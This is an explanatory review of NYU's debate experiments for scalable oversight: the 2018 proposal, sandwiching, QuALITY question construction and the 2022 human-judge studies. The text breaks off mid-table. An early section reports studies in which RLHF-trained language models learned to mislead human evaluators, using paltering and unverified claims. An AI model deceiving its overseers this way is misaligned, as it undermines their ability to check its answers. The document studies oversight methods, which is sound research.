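# The NYU debate experiments with human judges on hidden-passage reading comprehension

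## Why test debate on a text the judge cannot read

In AI safety research, debate means that two experts argue for opposing answers to a question and a less informed judge decides between them. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at New York University (NYU) tested the idea, mostly on reading comprehension and at first with people in every role. The experts had read a short story, and a judge who had not read it used what they wrote to answer a hard question about it. In both 2022 studies, the judges could open the whole story and skim it for a limited time. In the reading experiments from 2023 onwards, judges could not open the story.

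### Experts whose answers nobody can check

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the NYU work, Samuel Bowman (2023) imagines asking a language model for molecules that might treat a new disease. The model might combine more evidence than any human could, but Bowman thinks its answer is pretty useless if the model does this unreliably and nobody knows why it gave that answer. The problem starts in training, because a trainer who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one cannot reward the right one. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot check unaided.

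Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make language models useful, has this problem. People score or rank the model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted scores. This process rewards truth only to the extent that the raters' judgments reflect it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the main paper of the NYU series, that where raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it becomes truthful.

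Later experiments support this worry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the training with a reward based on the correct answers, correctness went up, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well, so its explanations convinced few people. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also raised the rates of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Both teams ran the training themselves, so their results show what the incentive can do but are weaker evidence of how often commercial systems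 behave this way.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. RLHF suits tasks that people cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as making a robot do a backflip. For harder tasks, people can neither do the work nor recognise good work, because a flaw may be too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also have flaws that need pointing out, and so on. Debate turns this chain of criticism into a game.

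In the simplest version of debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents are equally capable and learn by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs have done. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the idea, compares the agents to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

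The case for debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues present as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies can expect its opponent to expose the lie and win, so training should push both agents towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say the claim is empirical. It could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others, so experiments are needed to test it.

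Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess a claim about passports, which is far easier than comparing every possible destination. The judge can rely on this one line of argument, without considering beaches or temperatures, because each side made its strongest available argument at every turn. This requires strong debaters. If Bob does not know about the expedited service, the debate ends with Alice's objection and the judge wrongly chooses Alaska.

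Debate also has a mathematical version, in which the judge is an algorithm H that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question q. By itself, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent can give H a piece of evidence x, H can answer the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check. If an opponent can then reply with y, the problem becomes whether some x survives every possible y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round extends this alternation of ∃ and ∀. With polynomially many rounds and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

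Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below 2^20 (roughly a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in two, and Bob picks again. After twenty splits, they are arguing about a single number. The judge, who until then only had to add and subtract, checks whether that number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

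Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. Human judges are not algorithms, and the paper lists ways they might fail, such as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.

### Replacing "thinks better" with "knows more"

The proposal was hard to test in 2018 because language models were too weak to debate in words, and few systems of any kind were better than people at the tasks of interest. Irving and colleagues got around this by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, to "replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'".

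"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program trained to recognise a digit from six bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two agents who could see the whole image each declared a digit, and one of them had to argue for a wrong one. They then took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest agent won on 85.2% of the images.

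They also sketched a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in front of a judge who cannot see it. The debaters may lie, but each can reveal one actual pixel of the photograph. They added that the same game would work with a Wikipedia page the judge has not seen, with one word revealed instead of one pixel. The 2023 NYU experiments closely resemble this version, but use a story instead of a Wikipedia page and short quotes instead of a single word.

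In the original debate proposal, agents choose which answers to defend and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The NYU experiments instead assigned the sides at random. Irving and colleagues had recommended this for experiments with people, because two human debaters might both be honest simply because they prefer to be. If an honest debater beat every liar, that would show that honesty is the best strategy, and so, the argument goes, that agents free to choose would learn it. Experiments with human debaters can test whether honesty wins, but not whether agents would learn it in training.

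### Sandwiching

Any test of oversight needs someone who knows the right answer, but the oversight problem concerns questions that nobody can answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group only grades the result at the end.

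Cotra's running example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness but tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra asked whether people without medical training could get better advice out of it, with clinicians judging their success afterwards. These people are in the position everyone would be in with a system that surpasses all human experts, except that clinicians can catch their mistakes.

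Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first experiment in this style at the AI company Anthropic. They simplified Cotra's design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the answer key of a multiple-choice test replaced the experts. One of their two tests was QuALITY, NYU researchers' set of questions about long stories. A story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a five-minute limit was meant to make capable readers need help.

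One of the five participants on that test answered 89% of the questions correctly without the model despite the time limit, compared with 49% for the other four. Bowman and colleagues reasonably left this person out of their results, since someone who hardly needs help cannot show whether the help works. But this shows a weakness of time limits, because a fast or clever reader can still do well.

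A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested two easy ways to turn capable people into non-experts: give them too little time, or withhold some relevant facts. The NYU studies limited the judges' time in 2022 and withheld the story from them in 2023.

### What a hidden story buys, and what it costs

*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) explains that good settings for sandwiching are hard to find. Long stories became a common substitute, largely for practical reasons. A test on a short story needs people who can spend half an hour reading it, whereas a test on medicine needs clinicians. Someone who is an expert on one story can also judge a debate about another, and in the 2023 study 19 people filled both roles. The answer key already exists, and the story supplies hard evidence, because a debater can misdescribe a scene but cannot alter a passage that the platform has copied word for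 word. This matters for the theory too, since Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the parts of the hidden material shown to the judge cannot be false.

Fiction is also convenient because general knowledge is almost no help in working out what happened aboard an invented spaceship, so nearly everything the judge comes to believe must come from the debaters. But this design provides little evidence about belief bias, because judges don't have prior opinions about the spaceship to protect, as they usually would have in disputes about politics or medicine.

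The larger problem is that hiding a text from the judge doesn't fully reproduce the difficulty of supervising a system that reasons better than any human. The judge could understand every sentence of the story if shown it, while the supervisor could have all the evidence and still fail to follow it. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" With hidden stories, the debaters' advantage is knowledge, but in tasks that depend on reasoning it may be something else. Bowman also pointed out that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted all of it, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read the story.

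*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection made by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who noted that combining privileged access with verified quotes creates an information asymmetry and limits how fully such tests can evaluate the advantages that theory predicts for debate. This is a fair objection to treating hidden stories as a rehearsal for superhuman AI. It has less force if they are only a setting where debate ought to work if it works anywhere, which is the best way to read the early NYU results.

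### The NYU series

- **April 2022, one round.** Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one written argument for each of two answers, along with 90 seconds in which they could open the entire story. Bowman announced the study under the title *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022).
- **October 2022, two rounds.** Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a written rebuttal to each argument. Judges had five minutes for each judgment, again with the story available.
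- **November 2023, live debate.** Michael and colleagues let judges question two debaters over several rounds and compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges saw nothing of the story except the quotes that the experts chose.
- **2024, code pilots.** *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes two small trials in which people who could not program judged language models arguing about what a piece of code would output. The team wanted a gap in understanding as well as in information, and dropped the project in that form after the pilots.
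- **September 2024, model training.** *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), from a project that Samuel Arnesen led with David Rein and Julian Michael, moved from human debaters to language models that the researchers trained to win.

In 2022, judges had timed access to the story except in a pilot for the October study, where they first answered from the arguments and quotes alone and opened the story only afterwards. The researchers used the pilot to select the better judges and set the time limit for the main experiment.

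Bowman links most of these projects. He led NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024, according to his web page, and now works at Anthropic while on long-term leave from the university. He is the last author of both 2022 papers and the 2023 paper. Alicia Parrish is first author of both 2022 papers, and Harsh Trivedi of Stony Brook University is second author. Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and Rein share first authorship of the 2023 paper.

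In the 2022 papers, Parrish and Trivedi's team saw their collection of arguments as a first step towards training models to explain and defend competing answers, so they tested judges partly to check whether such explanations would help anyone. By 2023 the researchers were studying the debate procedure itself, with human debaters standing in for future AI systems. Bowman says they used people because, when the work began, language models could only just manage questions about stories of this length and were not reliable enough to make interesting opponents.

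## How the stories, questions and answer pairs were chosen

A question about a hidden story is useful for debate only if people who have read the story can answer it, people who haven't read it cannot, and at least one wrong answer is plausible enough to defend. The NYU researchers already had thousands of candidate questions in QuALITY, the dataset Anthropic used in its 2022 sandwiching experiment. Several of the researchers had built it to test whether language models could understand long documents. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid people to write questions that careful readers would answer correctly but hurried readers would not.

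### Readers with 45 seconds and readers with an hour

The team hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each passage, and each wrote ten questions about it with four possible answers per question. Of the 381 passages, 285 came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and were mostly science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. The other 96 were articles from the magazine Slate and other non-fiction. The team cut texts off at 6,000 words, which shortened about 40% of the Gutenberg stories.

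Five people then tried each question under time pressure. They read the question and its four options, opened the passage, and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The passage then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. Other people read the whole passage without a time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Three of these untimed readers answered each question in the training set, and five answered each question in the development and test sets. They also said whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the passage someone would need to answer it, and which of the options they had rejected was the most tempting.

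For each question, the team used the majority answer among the untimed readers and the question writer as the key. It dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. On about 4% of the original questions, the key differed from the writer's intended answer.

Questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into a subset called QuALITY-HARD, which holds 3,360 of them, half of the dataset. Writers earned a bonus for writing these harder questions.

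A "hard" question here is one whose answer is hard to find in 45 seconds. The evidence suggests that many of these questions don't require reading the whole passage, although Bowman, in the talk about the NYU work, said nobody could answer them without a full read-through. Untimed readers rated only 26.1% of the HARD questions as needing a third or more of the passage, against 21.7% of the easy ones. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test for language models, reused 202 of the questions and found that extracting the right paragraphs was enough to solve most of them.

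Pang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. Even when they gave a model the sentences that best matched the correct answer, it got at most 78.3% right, about 15 points below people. But models of that period also misread many short texts, so the gap may have had little to do with missing context. If most HARD questions depend on only a few paragraphs, they suit debate, because debaters can only show the judge short quotes. Much of the debaters' advantage over the judge would then come from knowing which paragraphs matter.

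### From four options to two

A debate with two sides needs two answers, so the researchers paired the correct answer with one of the three wrong ones. A judge guessing at random would therefore be right 50% of the time instead of 25%. The pairing also makes the choice of wrong answer important, because an implausible one would leave the dishonest debater with little to argue.

One pair from the 2023 experiment concerns *The Cool War*, a comic spy story. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet agent, sold small arms to the Cubans. The answer marked correct is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. At the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The dishonest debater can quote this line to support the distractor, so the honest debater has to show that later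 events matter more.

For the 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues worked from a draft of QuALITY. A wrong option qualified for use if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor. About half of the chosen options met both conditions. Because an option could qualify on the untimed readers' opinion alone, the rule did not guarantee that timed readers had found the question hard. Questions without a qualifying option were discarded. The two-round study reused the passages, questions and answer pairs.

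The untimed readers were good at spotting tempting answers. Judges given only the story and 90 seconds were right 62.5% of the time when the wrong option qualified on the untimed readers' opinion alone, and 70.2% when it qualified only because timed readers had chosen it. Because their judges were in nearly the same position as the timed readers, Parrish and colleagues had expected the reverse, and they had no compelling explanation for the result.

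For the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues took questions from QuALITY-HARD, using only the science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. They kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also required that readers had rated the question as needing more than a sentence or two of context, since a single quote might otherwise settle the debate. For the wrong answer, they always used the option that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor.

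These filters are looser than they sound. About 59% of the questions came from the training set, where "every untimed reader" means three people. If 70% of careful readers would choose the marked answer to a doubtful question, three out of three would choose it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and five out of five about a sixth of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The readers also disagreed a great deal about how much context a question needed and which distractor was best. Their median agreement was 0.12 on context and 0.21 on distractors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some questions that one quote could settle probably got through.

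Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tightened the rules again for their later debates between language models on QuALITY, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Every untimed reader also had to find the question unambiguous, and the writer's intended answer had to match the key. For the experiments with human judges, they dropped questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense once two of the four options are removed. They also never gave human judges a second question about the same story. The training and development sets together contain only 204 Gutenberg stories, and 200 usable questions remained.

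### What judges believed before the debate

The stories in the 2023 debates averaged 27,700 characters, or about 6,300 tokens (roughly words and punctuation marks). After reading only the question and the two answers, the judge stated a credence, the probability they assigned to an answer. This opening credence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%.

This is the main evidence that using fiction kept judges from relying on prior knowledge. A judge who knows the history of the Cold War still does not know what the fictional character Pashkov was doing.

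An initial credence of 50% suggests that a judge thought they were guessing, but their guess might still have been better than chance. Judges were scored only on their final credence and the number of rounds, so they had little reason to think hard about the first number, and some may have entered 50% out of habit. The wording of a question can also hint at the correct answer. One judge had to decide whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" in the story *Muck Man* was superhuman powers, or efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence. The judge put 55% on the prison sentence, partly because it seemed too clever to be a made-up distractor, and it was correct.

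Models can also pick up such clues. Pang and colleagues trained several on the questions and options without the passages, and the best got 43.3% right on the full test set and 38.2% on the HARD questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had tried to prevent this by minimising the overlap between the people who wrote the training questions and those who wrote the test questions, so that a model could not benefit from learning one writer's habits.

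To measure how well people guess, Khan and colleagues showed human judges a question and its two answers with no story, quotes or arguments. The judges were right 60% of the time. They made 480 judgements but on only 24 questions, so a few guessable ones could account for much of the gap between 60% and 50%. Khan and colleagues also tested debate on different questions. Even so, 60% is probably a fairer baseline than 50% for judging how much any procedure helped people. The 2023 experiment did not include this test.

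### When the marked answer is wrong

No judge can be expected to score 100%, because some of the answers marked correct are wrong or debatable. Pang and colleagues checked this by giving 367 questions to new readers, three per question, who could read the passage. The majority answer matched the answer key on 93.5% of the questions and on 89.1% of the HARD ones.

Michael and colleagues expected a higher figure for their own questions because they had kept only those on which all the untimed readers agreed with the key. They estimated it from a form that debaters filled in after each debate. The debaters, who had read the story and by then knew the marked answer, rated whether it was correct. A 5 meant it was right, a 3 that the two answers were equally defensible, and a 1 that it was wrong. They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%.

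If a perfect judge had an even chance of being right on questions rated 3 and always got those rated 1 or 2 wrong, its accuracy would be 92%. It would lose 5 percentage points on the questions rated 3 and 3 points on those rated 1 or 2. Michael and colleagues give about 92.5%, and the difference could come from rounding in the published percentages.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts every question rated 4 as perfectly clear, which is generous, but a judge can also get a broken question right by guessing what its writer had in mind. The instructions encouraged this by asking judges to find the answer that the writer had marked as correct. One debate about the story *Rx* asked which specialties the Red and Green Doctors had, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". In the story, the two services stand for medicine and surgery, so both options were wrong. The debater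 assigned "Blood, Brain" admitted this in the opening statement and then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. The judge was deeply confused but put 60% on "Unknown", the marked answer, so the debate counted as a success.

Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys make differences between methods look smaller than they are. Let *a* be the share of clear questions on which a judge finds the better answer. If judges can only guess on 10% of questions and the key is wrong on another 3%, their measured accuracy is 0.87*a* + 0.05 + 0.03(1 − *a*), or 0.84*a* + 0.08. A true gap of 10 points between two methods would then be measured as about 8. This assumes that bad questions are equally common under both methods, which random assignment would make likely but not guarantee in a sample of a hundred or so sessions.

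Bad questions also matter more as judges improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining mistakes. Once a method has eliminated most other mistakes, further progress is hard to see. A judge who scored 92% on these questions might already be making no real errors.

### When the judge may have read the story

The stories are old enough that few participants would have read them. However, they are free to download, so they are very likely in language models' training data. This is harmless when a model debates, since debaters have the story anyway, but a model acting as judge might answer from memory and ignore the debate. Its accuracy would then look like evidence that debate works, and debaters trained on its verdicts would learn little from them.

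One way to check whether a model judge already remembers the answers is to ask it the questions with no help. Khan and colleagues did so partly for this reason, and their model judge was right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. The same kind of model got 92.5% when it could read the whole story. That happens to match the estimated ceiling for the 2023 questions, but the two figures measure different things. The low score without the story suggests that the model did not simply remember the answers. The test could still miss some memory, because a model that recalls nothing from the question alone might recognise the story once a debater quotes from it.

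The result also applies only to the models tested. The 2023 questions came from QuALITY's training and development sets, whose answers, unlike the test set's, are public. A newer model may therefore have seen the stories, questions and correct answers, so anyone using one as a judge would need to rerun the no-help test.

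## Written arguments and rebuttals: the two 2022 studies

The judges in the 2022 studies were people, so there was no concern that a model might remember the story. They could scroll through or search the whole text until their time ran out. Bowman described reading time as the project's "expertise variable". The goal was for people to answer reliably without taking the time to read the full text, which is about 20 minutes.

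The experiments did not save that time, because the people who wrote the arguments read the stories. Bowman called this an oracle setting, in which skilled and well-paid people did a job that the researchers eventually wanted a language model to do.

### One argument for each answer

For the April study, Parrish and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and chose 26 of 112 applicants for a paid test. The candidates studied ten sample arguments and then wrote ten of their own about a new passage. Two of the researchers graded every set, partly on how closely a judge would have to read an argument to get its point. They hired the best 14 of the 24 people who finished.

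These writers read one passage at a time and defended one of two answers to each of about 14 questions on it. An argument could run to 500 characters, or roughly 85 words, and the writer had to support it with one to three snippets of at most 250 characters highlighted in the passage. About half of the answers each writer defended were correct. The researchers did not tell the writers which ones, though someone who had just read the story would usually know.

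Writers earned $18 per passage, plus a bonus for each judge who picked their answer. The bonus was 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Judges were right about 70% of the time, so writers earned an average bonus of 7 cents per judge (0.7 × 10) for an honest argument and 15 cents (0.3 × 50) for a dishonest one. This gave them good reason to try hard when defending wrong answers, where a weak effort would have made debate look better than it is. The team released a dataset of 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers, on 112 passages.

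One of the questions is what clearly showed the humility of Si Pond, the main character of Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963). Si is a space pilot who retires at thirty and goes out to celebrate in the Kudos Room, a smart hotel bar in Manhattan. The answer marked correct is that he did not realise the Kudos Room would treat him as a celebrity. The distractor is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet where his employers gave him a gold watch.

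The honest writer argued that Si is in awe of the bar, that he is taken aback when a woman called Natalie recognises him, and that he plays down his achievements. The snippet for the last point shows only Natalie noticing his space pin and Si replying "Yeah ... sure." Shortly afterwards, Reynolds describes Si "modestly" pointing out that two of his six runs only went to the Moon. The writer did not use this passage, which is probably the best evidence of humility in the story.

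The dishonest writer said little about how Si behaved at the banquet and instead argued that Si doesn't care about status symbols and wants only enough money to live on. One snippet shows that he would have preferred a more tangible reward than a watch. But in the story, Si sits through the speeches "grinning inwardly" because his employers can no longer make him fly, and it is the watch that Reynolds calls quaint. A reply could have pointed this out, but the April study allowed none, because the two writers worked independently and the judge saw only one argument from each.

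### Ninety seconds with the story

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had all scored above 90% on a reading test of five short passages, which 249 of 400 candidates passed. Judges could look at the question and its two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a 90-second timer, which revealed the whole passage and anything else included in their experimental condition. When the time ran out, everything but the question and answers disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose.

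The study compared three conditions. In the first, P, the judge had only the passage. In PS, the judge also had the snippets that the two writers had chosen, and clicking on one jumped to its place in the story and highlighted it. In PSA, the judge also had both arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition. Every judge worked in all three conditions at different times but never saw the same question twice. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they were right, and found out immediately whether they were.

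About one task in ten checked whether judges were paying attention. In PS and PSA, for example, the researchers attached snippets or an argument from a different question to the wrong answer, so the right answer was clear to anyone who made an effort. The typical judge got 88.9% of these tasks right, and the researchers barred the 6.2% of judges who scored below 60%. Carelessness therefore explains little of the results that follow.

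### The quotes helped and the arguments did not

Parrish and colleagues chart the overall results without giving averages, but an appendix gives accuracy for three groups of questions, sorted by how the distractor qualified. About half of the questions are in the first group.

| Why the distractor qualified | Passage only (P) | Passage and snippets (PS) | Passage, snippets and arguments (PSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
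| Tempted both timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Tempted timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Tempted untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect and reported no significance test for this comparison.

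A rough calculation suggests that the arguments may have done slight harm. The released questions alone imply about 4,400 judgements per condition (1,472 questions with three judges each). If the judgements were independent, the gap between two conditions would have a standard error of about one point, and the overall drop from PS to PSA is between two and three points. The real uncertainty could be larger because the same people answered many questions. Even so, a benefit from the arguments seems unlikely.

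The comparison also has an unusual baseline, because judges in the PS condition already had much of what a debate provides. Their snippets came from the debaters, who had read the whole story and picked out the lines that best supported each side. These judges did better than judges who had to search the story alone. The April study found no benefit from adding the prose that the debaters wrote around their quotes, but judges who had the passage, quotes and arguments still did 1 to 5 points better than judges with only the passage.

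Lack of time does not seem to explain the result, although 90 seconds is short for reading two arguments and up to six snippets and checking them against a story. While the writers were still working, the team tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds on a separate pool of judges, after several people complained that they could not finish reading the arguments. Longer limits made almost no difference. The small gain was mostly in the P condition, which had no arguments to read, and judges with 120 seconds did slightly worse than those with 90.

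The judges in the main experiment did not use all the time they had. Half of them answered within 69 seconds in P, 54 seconds in PS and 57 seconds in PSA. The two arguments about Si Pond total about 165 words, which most people would need more than half a minute to read, yet the median time was only three seconds longer in PSA than in PS. Judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the snippets and the story. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may have been too short and that people may have rushed at every limit tested. Their pilot rules out a big difference between one minute and two, but not between two minutes and ten.

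### Longer arguments and wary judges

Judges responded to the arguments, but partly to the wrong features. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges who chose its answer by about 1.2 points, relative to the share who chose it with only the passage. Every extra snippet added 4.2 points in PSA and 2.8 points in PS. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length did not help judges identify the correct answer.

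Parrish and colleagues then surveyed the 102 judges who had done at least ten tasks in each condition, and 91 replied. Fifty-one reported using the arguments. Twenty-one, or nearly a quarter, had either ignored them from the start or given up on them after feeling misled. The researchers could not classify the other 19. Judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

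This wariness makes sense, because judges knew that one argument in every pair defended a wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues call general mistrust logical and perhaps desirable, but they had not meant people to stop reading the arguments. They asked whether a method that gives people misleading information from the outset is misguided, and answered that language models already give people false explanations, which may do more harm when nobody has warned the reader. Mistrust does not fully explain the result, however. People who used the arguments did no better than people who ignored them, which suggests the arguments were not useful.

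Judges also differed a great deal. Those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43, and the researchers suspect that some were better at guessing which words to search for. Practice added about four points to accuracy in every condition. Accuracy under timed access therefore depends on skill at searching as well as weighing arguments, and only the second matters for debate.

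### Adding a rebuttal

Debate is supposed to work because each side can expose the other's mistakes, but the April study didn't include this step. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the omission might explain their result. Bowman thought that a single exchange would need "an extremely careful judge", and that more turns would be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence the debate.

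Two people who commented on Bowman's announcement disagreed about whether debate could work on these questions. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle them, though the debates might have to become complicated. If they could not, he thought it would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had run debates on a short story, did not expect the method to work reliably on such texts. Many disputes were about what a passage implied, and the debaters could not fully explain their readings, which rested on word choice, style and prior expectations. The question about Si Pond's humility arguably raises this kind of dispute.

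For the October study, Parrish and colleagues reused the April arguments and hired new writers to rebut them. Each writer received six passages with 10 to 14 questions apiece. For each question, the writer saw both arguments and wrote a rebuttal to one, adding further snippets if they wished. The researchers told writers to respond to the argument itself, not merely restate the case for the other side. The main text lists 10 writers, but an appendix lists 12.

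The bonuses were again larger for the harder job of defending a wrong answer. A writer arguing for the correct answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while a writer arguing for a wrong answer earned 75 cents. The larger bonus was also paid when a judge declined to choose, so a dishonest writer could earn it just by creating enough doubt.

The researchers' printed example, which they picked at random, shows what a rebuttal can add. It concerns Smith's story *The Snare* (1956), in which an alien ship on the Moon traps four people and carries them off to its makers' planet. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the distractor is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are hunting them. In the first round, the honest writer quoted the ship's worry about displeasing its masters and noted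 that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer, who wrote separately, did not respond to these points and argued that masters who want their captives undamaged sound like bounty hunters.

The second dishonest writer then called the honest argument "deceptive" for hiding the masters' ill intent, citing two quotes. The first, "The end of the line", sounds like a threat, but in Smith's story a passenger grunts it on reaching a blank wall at the end of a corridor. The second, which compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare, does describe the trap, but in the same speech the passenger explains that the aliens want to study them. The honest rebuttal quoted the machine: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge who read both rebuttals had good reason to prefer the correct answer, and one who clicked on the corridor quote would have seen that it had nothing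 to do with the ship's masters.

### Better judges and more time

The researchers also changed the judges. They hired on Upwork again, asking applicants to describe whether they found logic or evidence more helpful in assessing an argument, and to write a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. From 144 applications they took 32 people, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. They then kept the 16 who did best in a pilot.

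The time limit also came from the pilot, whose 16 judges took a median of 73 seconds to judge from the first arguments and quotes and another 117 seconds once they could open the story. A quarter of the judgements took longer than 101 seconds at the first stage and 195 seconds at the last, which add up to just under five minutes. In the main experiment, judges therefore had up to five minutes to judge from the first round and up to five more after the rebuttals, with the story open throughout. Ten minutes is about half the time Bowman estimated for reading a whole story, and far more than the 90 seconds in the April study.

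The second study had two conditions, because the April study had already shown that snippets help. Judges used the passage and snippets in one condition, and were also given arguments in the other. They answered on a seven-point slider, with three positions on each side for increasing confidence in that side's answer and a middle position for abstaining.

In a reply to Barnes, Bowman accepted that debate would fail to reach the right conclusion in a fair number of cases. The question was whether it would "fail gracefully", with every debate ending in either the correct answer or a draw. Abstention mattered because a judge who must always choose an answer cannot produce a draw.

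### Paying judges to admit doubt

To encourage judges to report their uncertainty honestly, Parrish and colleagues attached a payment to every slider position. An answer one notch from the middle earned 30 cents if right and cost 5 cents if wrong, while abstaining always earned 15 cents. A judge who is 65% sure can expect 0.65 × 30 − 0.35 × 5 ≈ 18 cents from that position, so answering pays better than abstaining. The two options pay equally on average for a judge who is 57% sure, which the researchers round to 60%. The boldest position, which earned 60 cents if right and cost 60 cents if wrong, is the best choice for anyone more than two-thirds sure.

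Judges were more confident than these payments justified. Some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive, or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded better. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter scheme, in which a cautious answer earned 35 cents if right and cost 17 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 20 cents. The same judge, 65% sure, can now expect 0.65 × 35 − 0.35 × 17 ≈ 17 cents from answering, so abstaining is the better choice. The break-even point rises to 71%, though the researchers give it as 75% because they calculated the payoffs in steps of five percentage points. They also told judges that abstaining was much better than being wrong, and that nobody would lose the work for abstaining often.

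### What the rebuttals changed

The table below gives the share of judgements that were correct, wrong or abstentions. The last column gives the share that were correct when abstentions are excluded.

| Bonus scheme and stage | Judge saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme, before rebuttals | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
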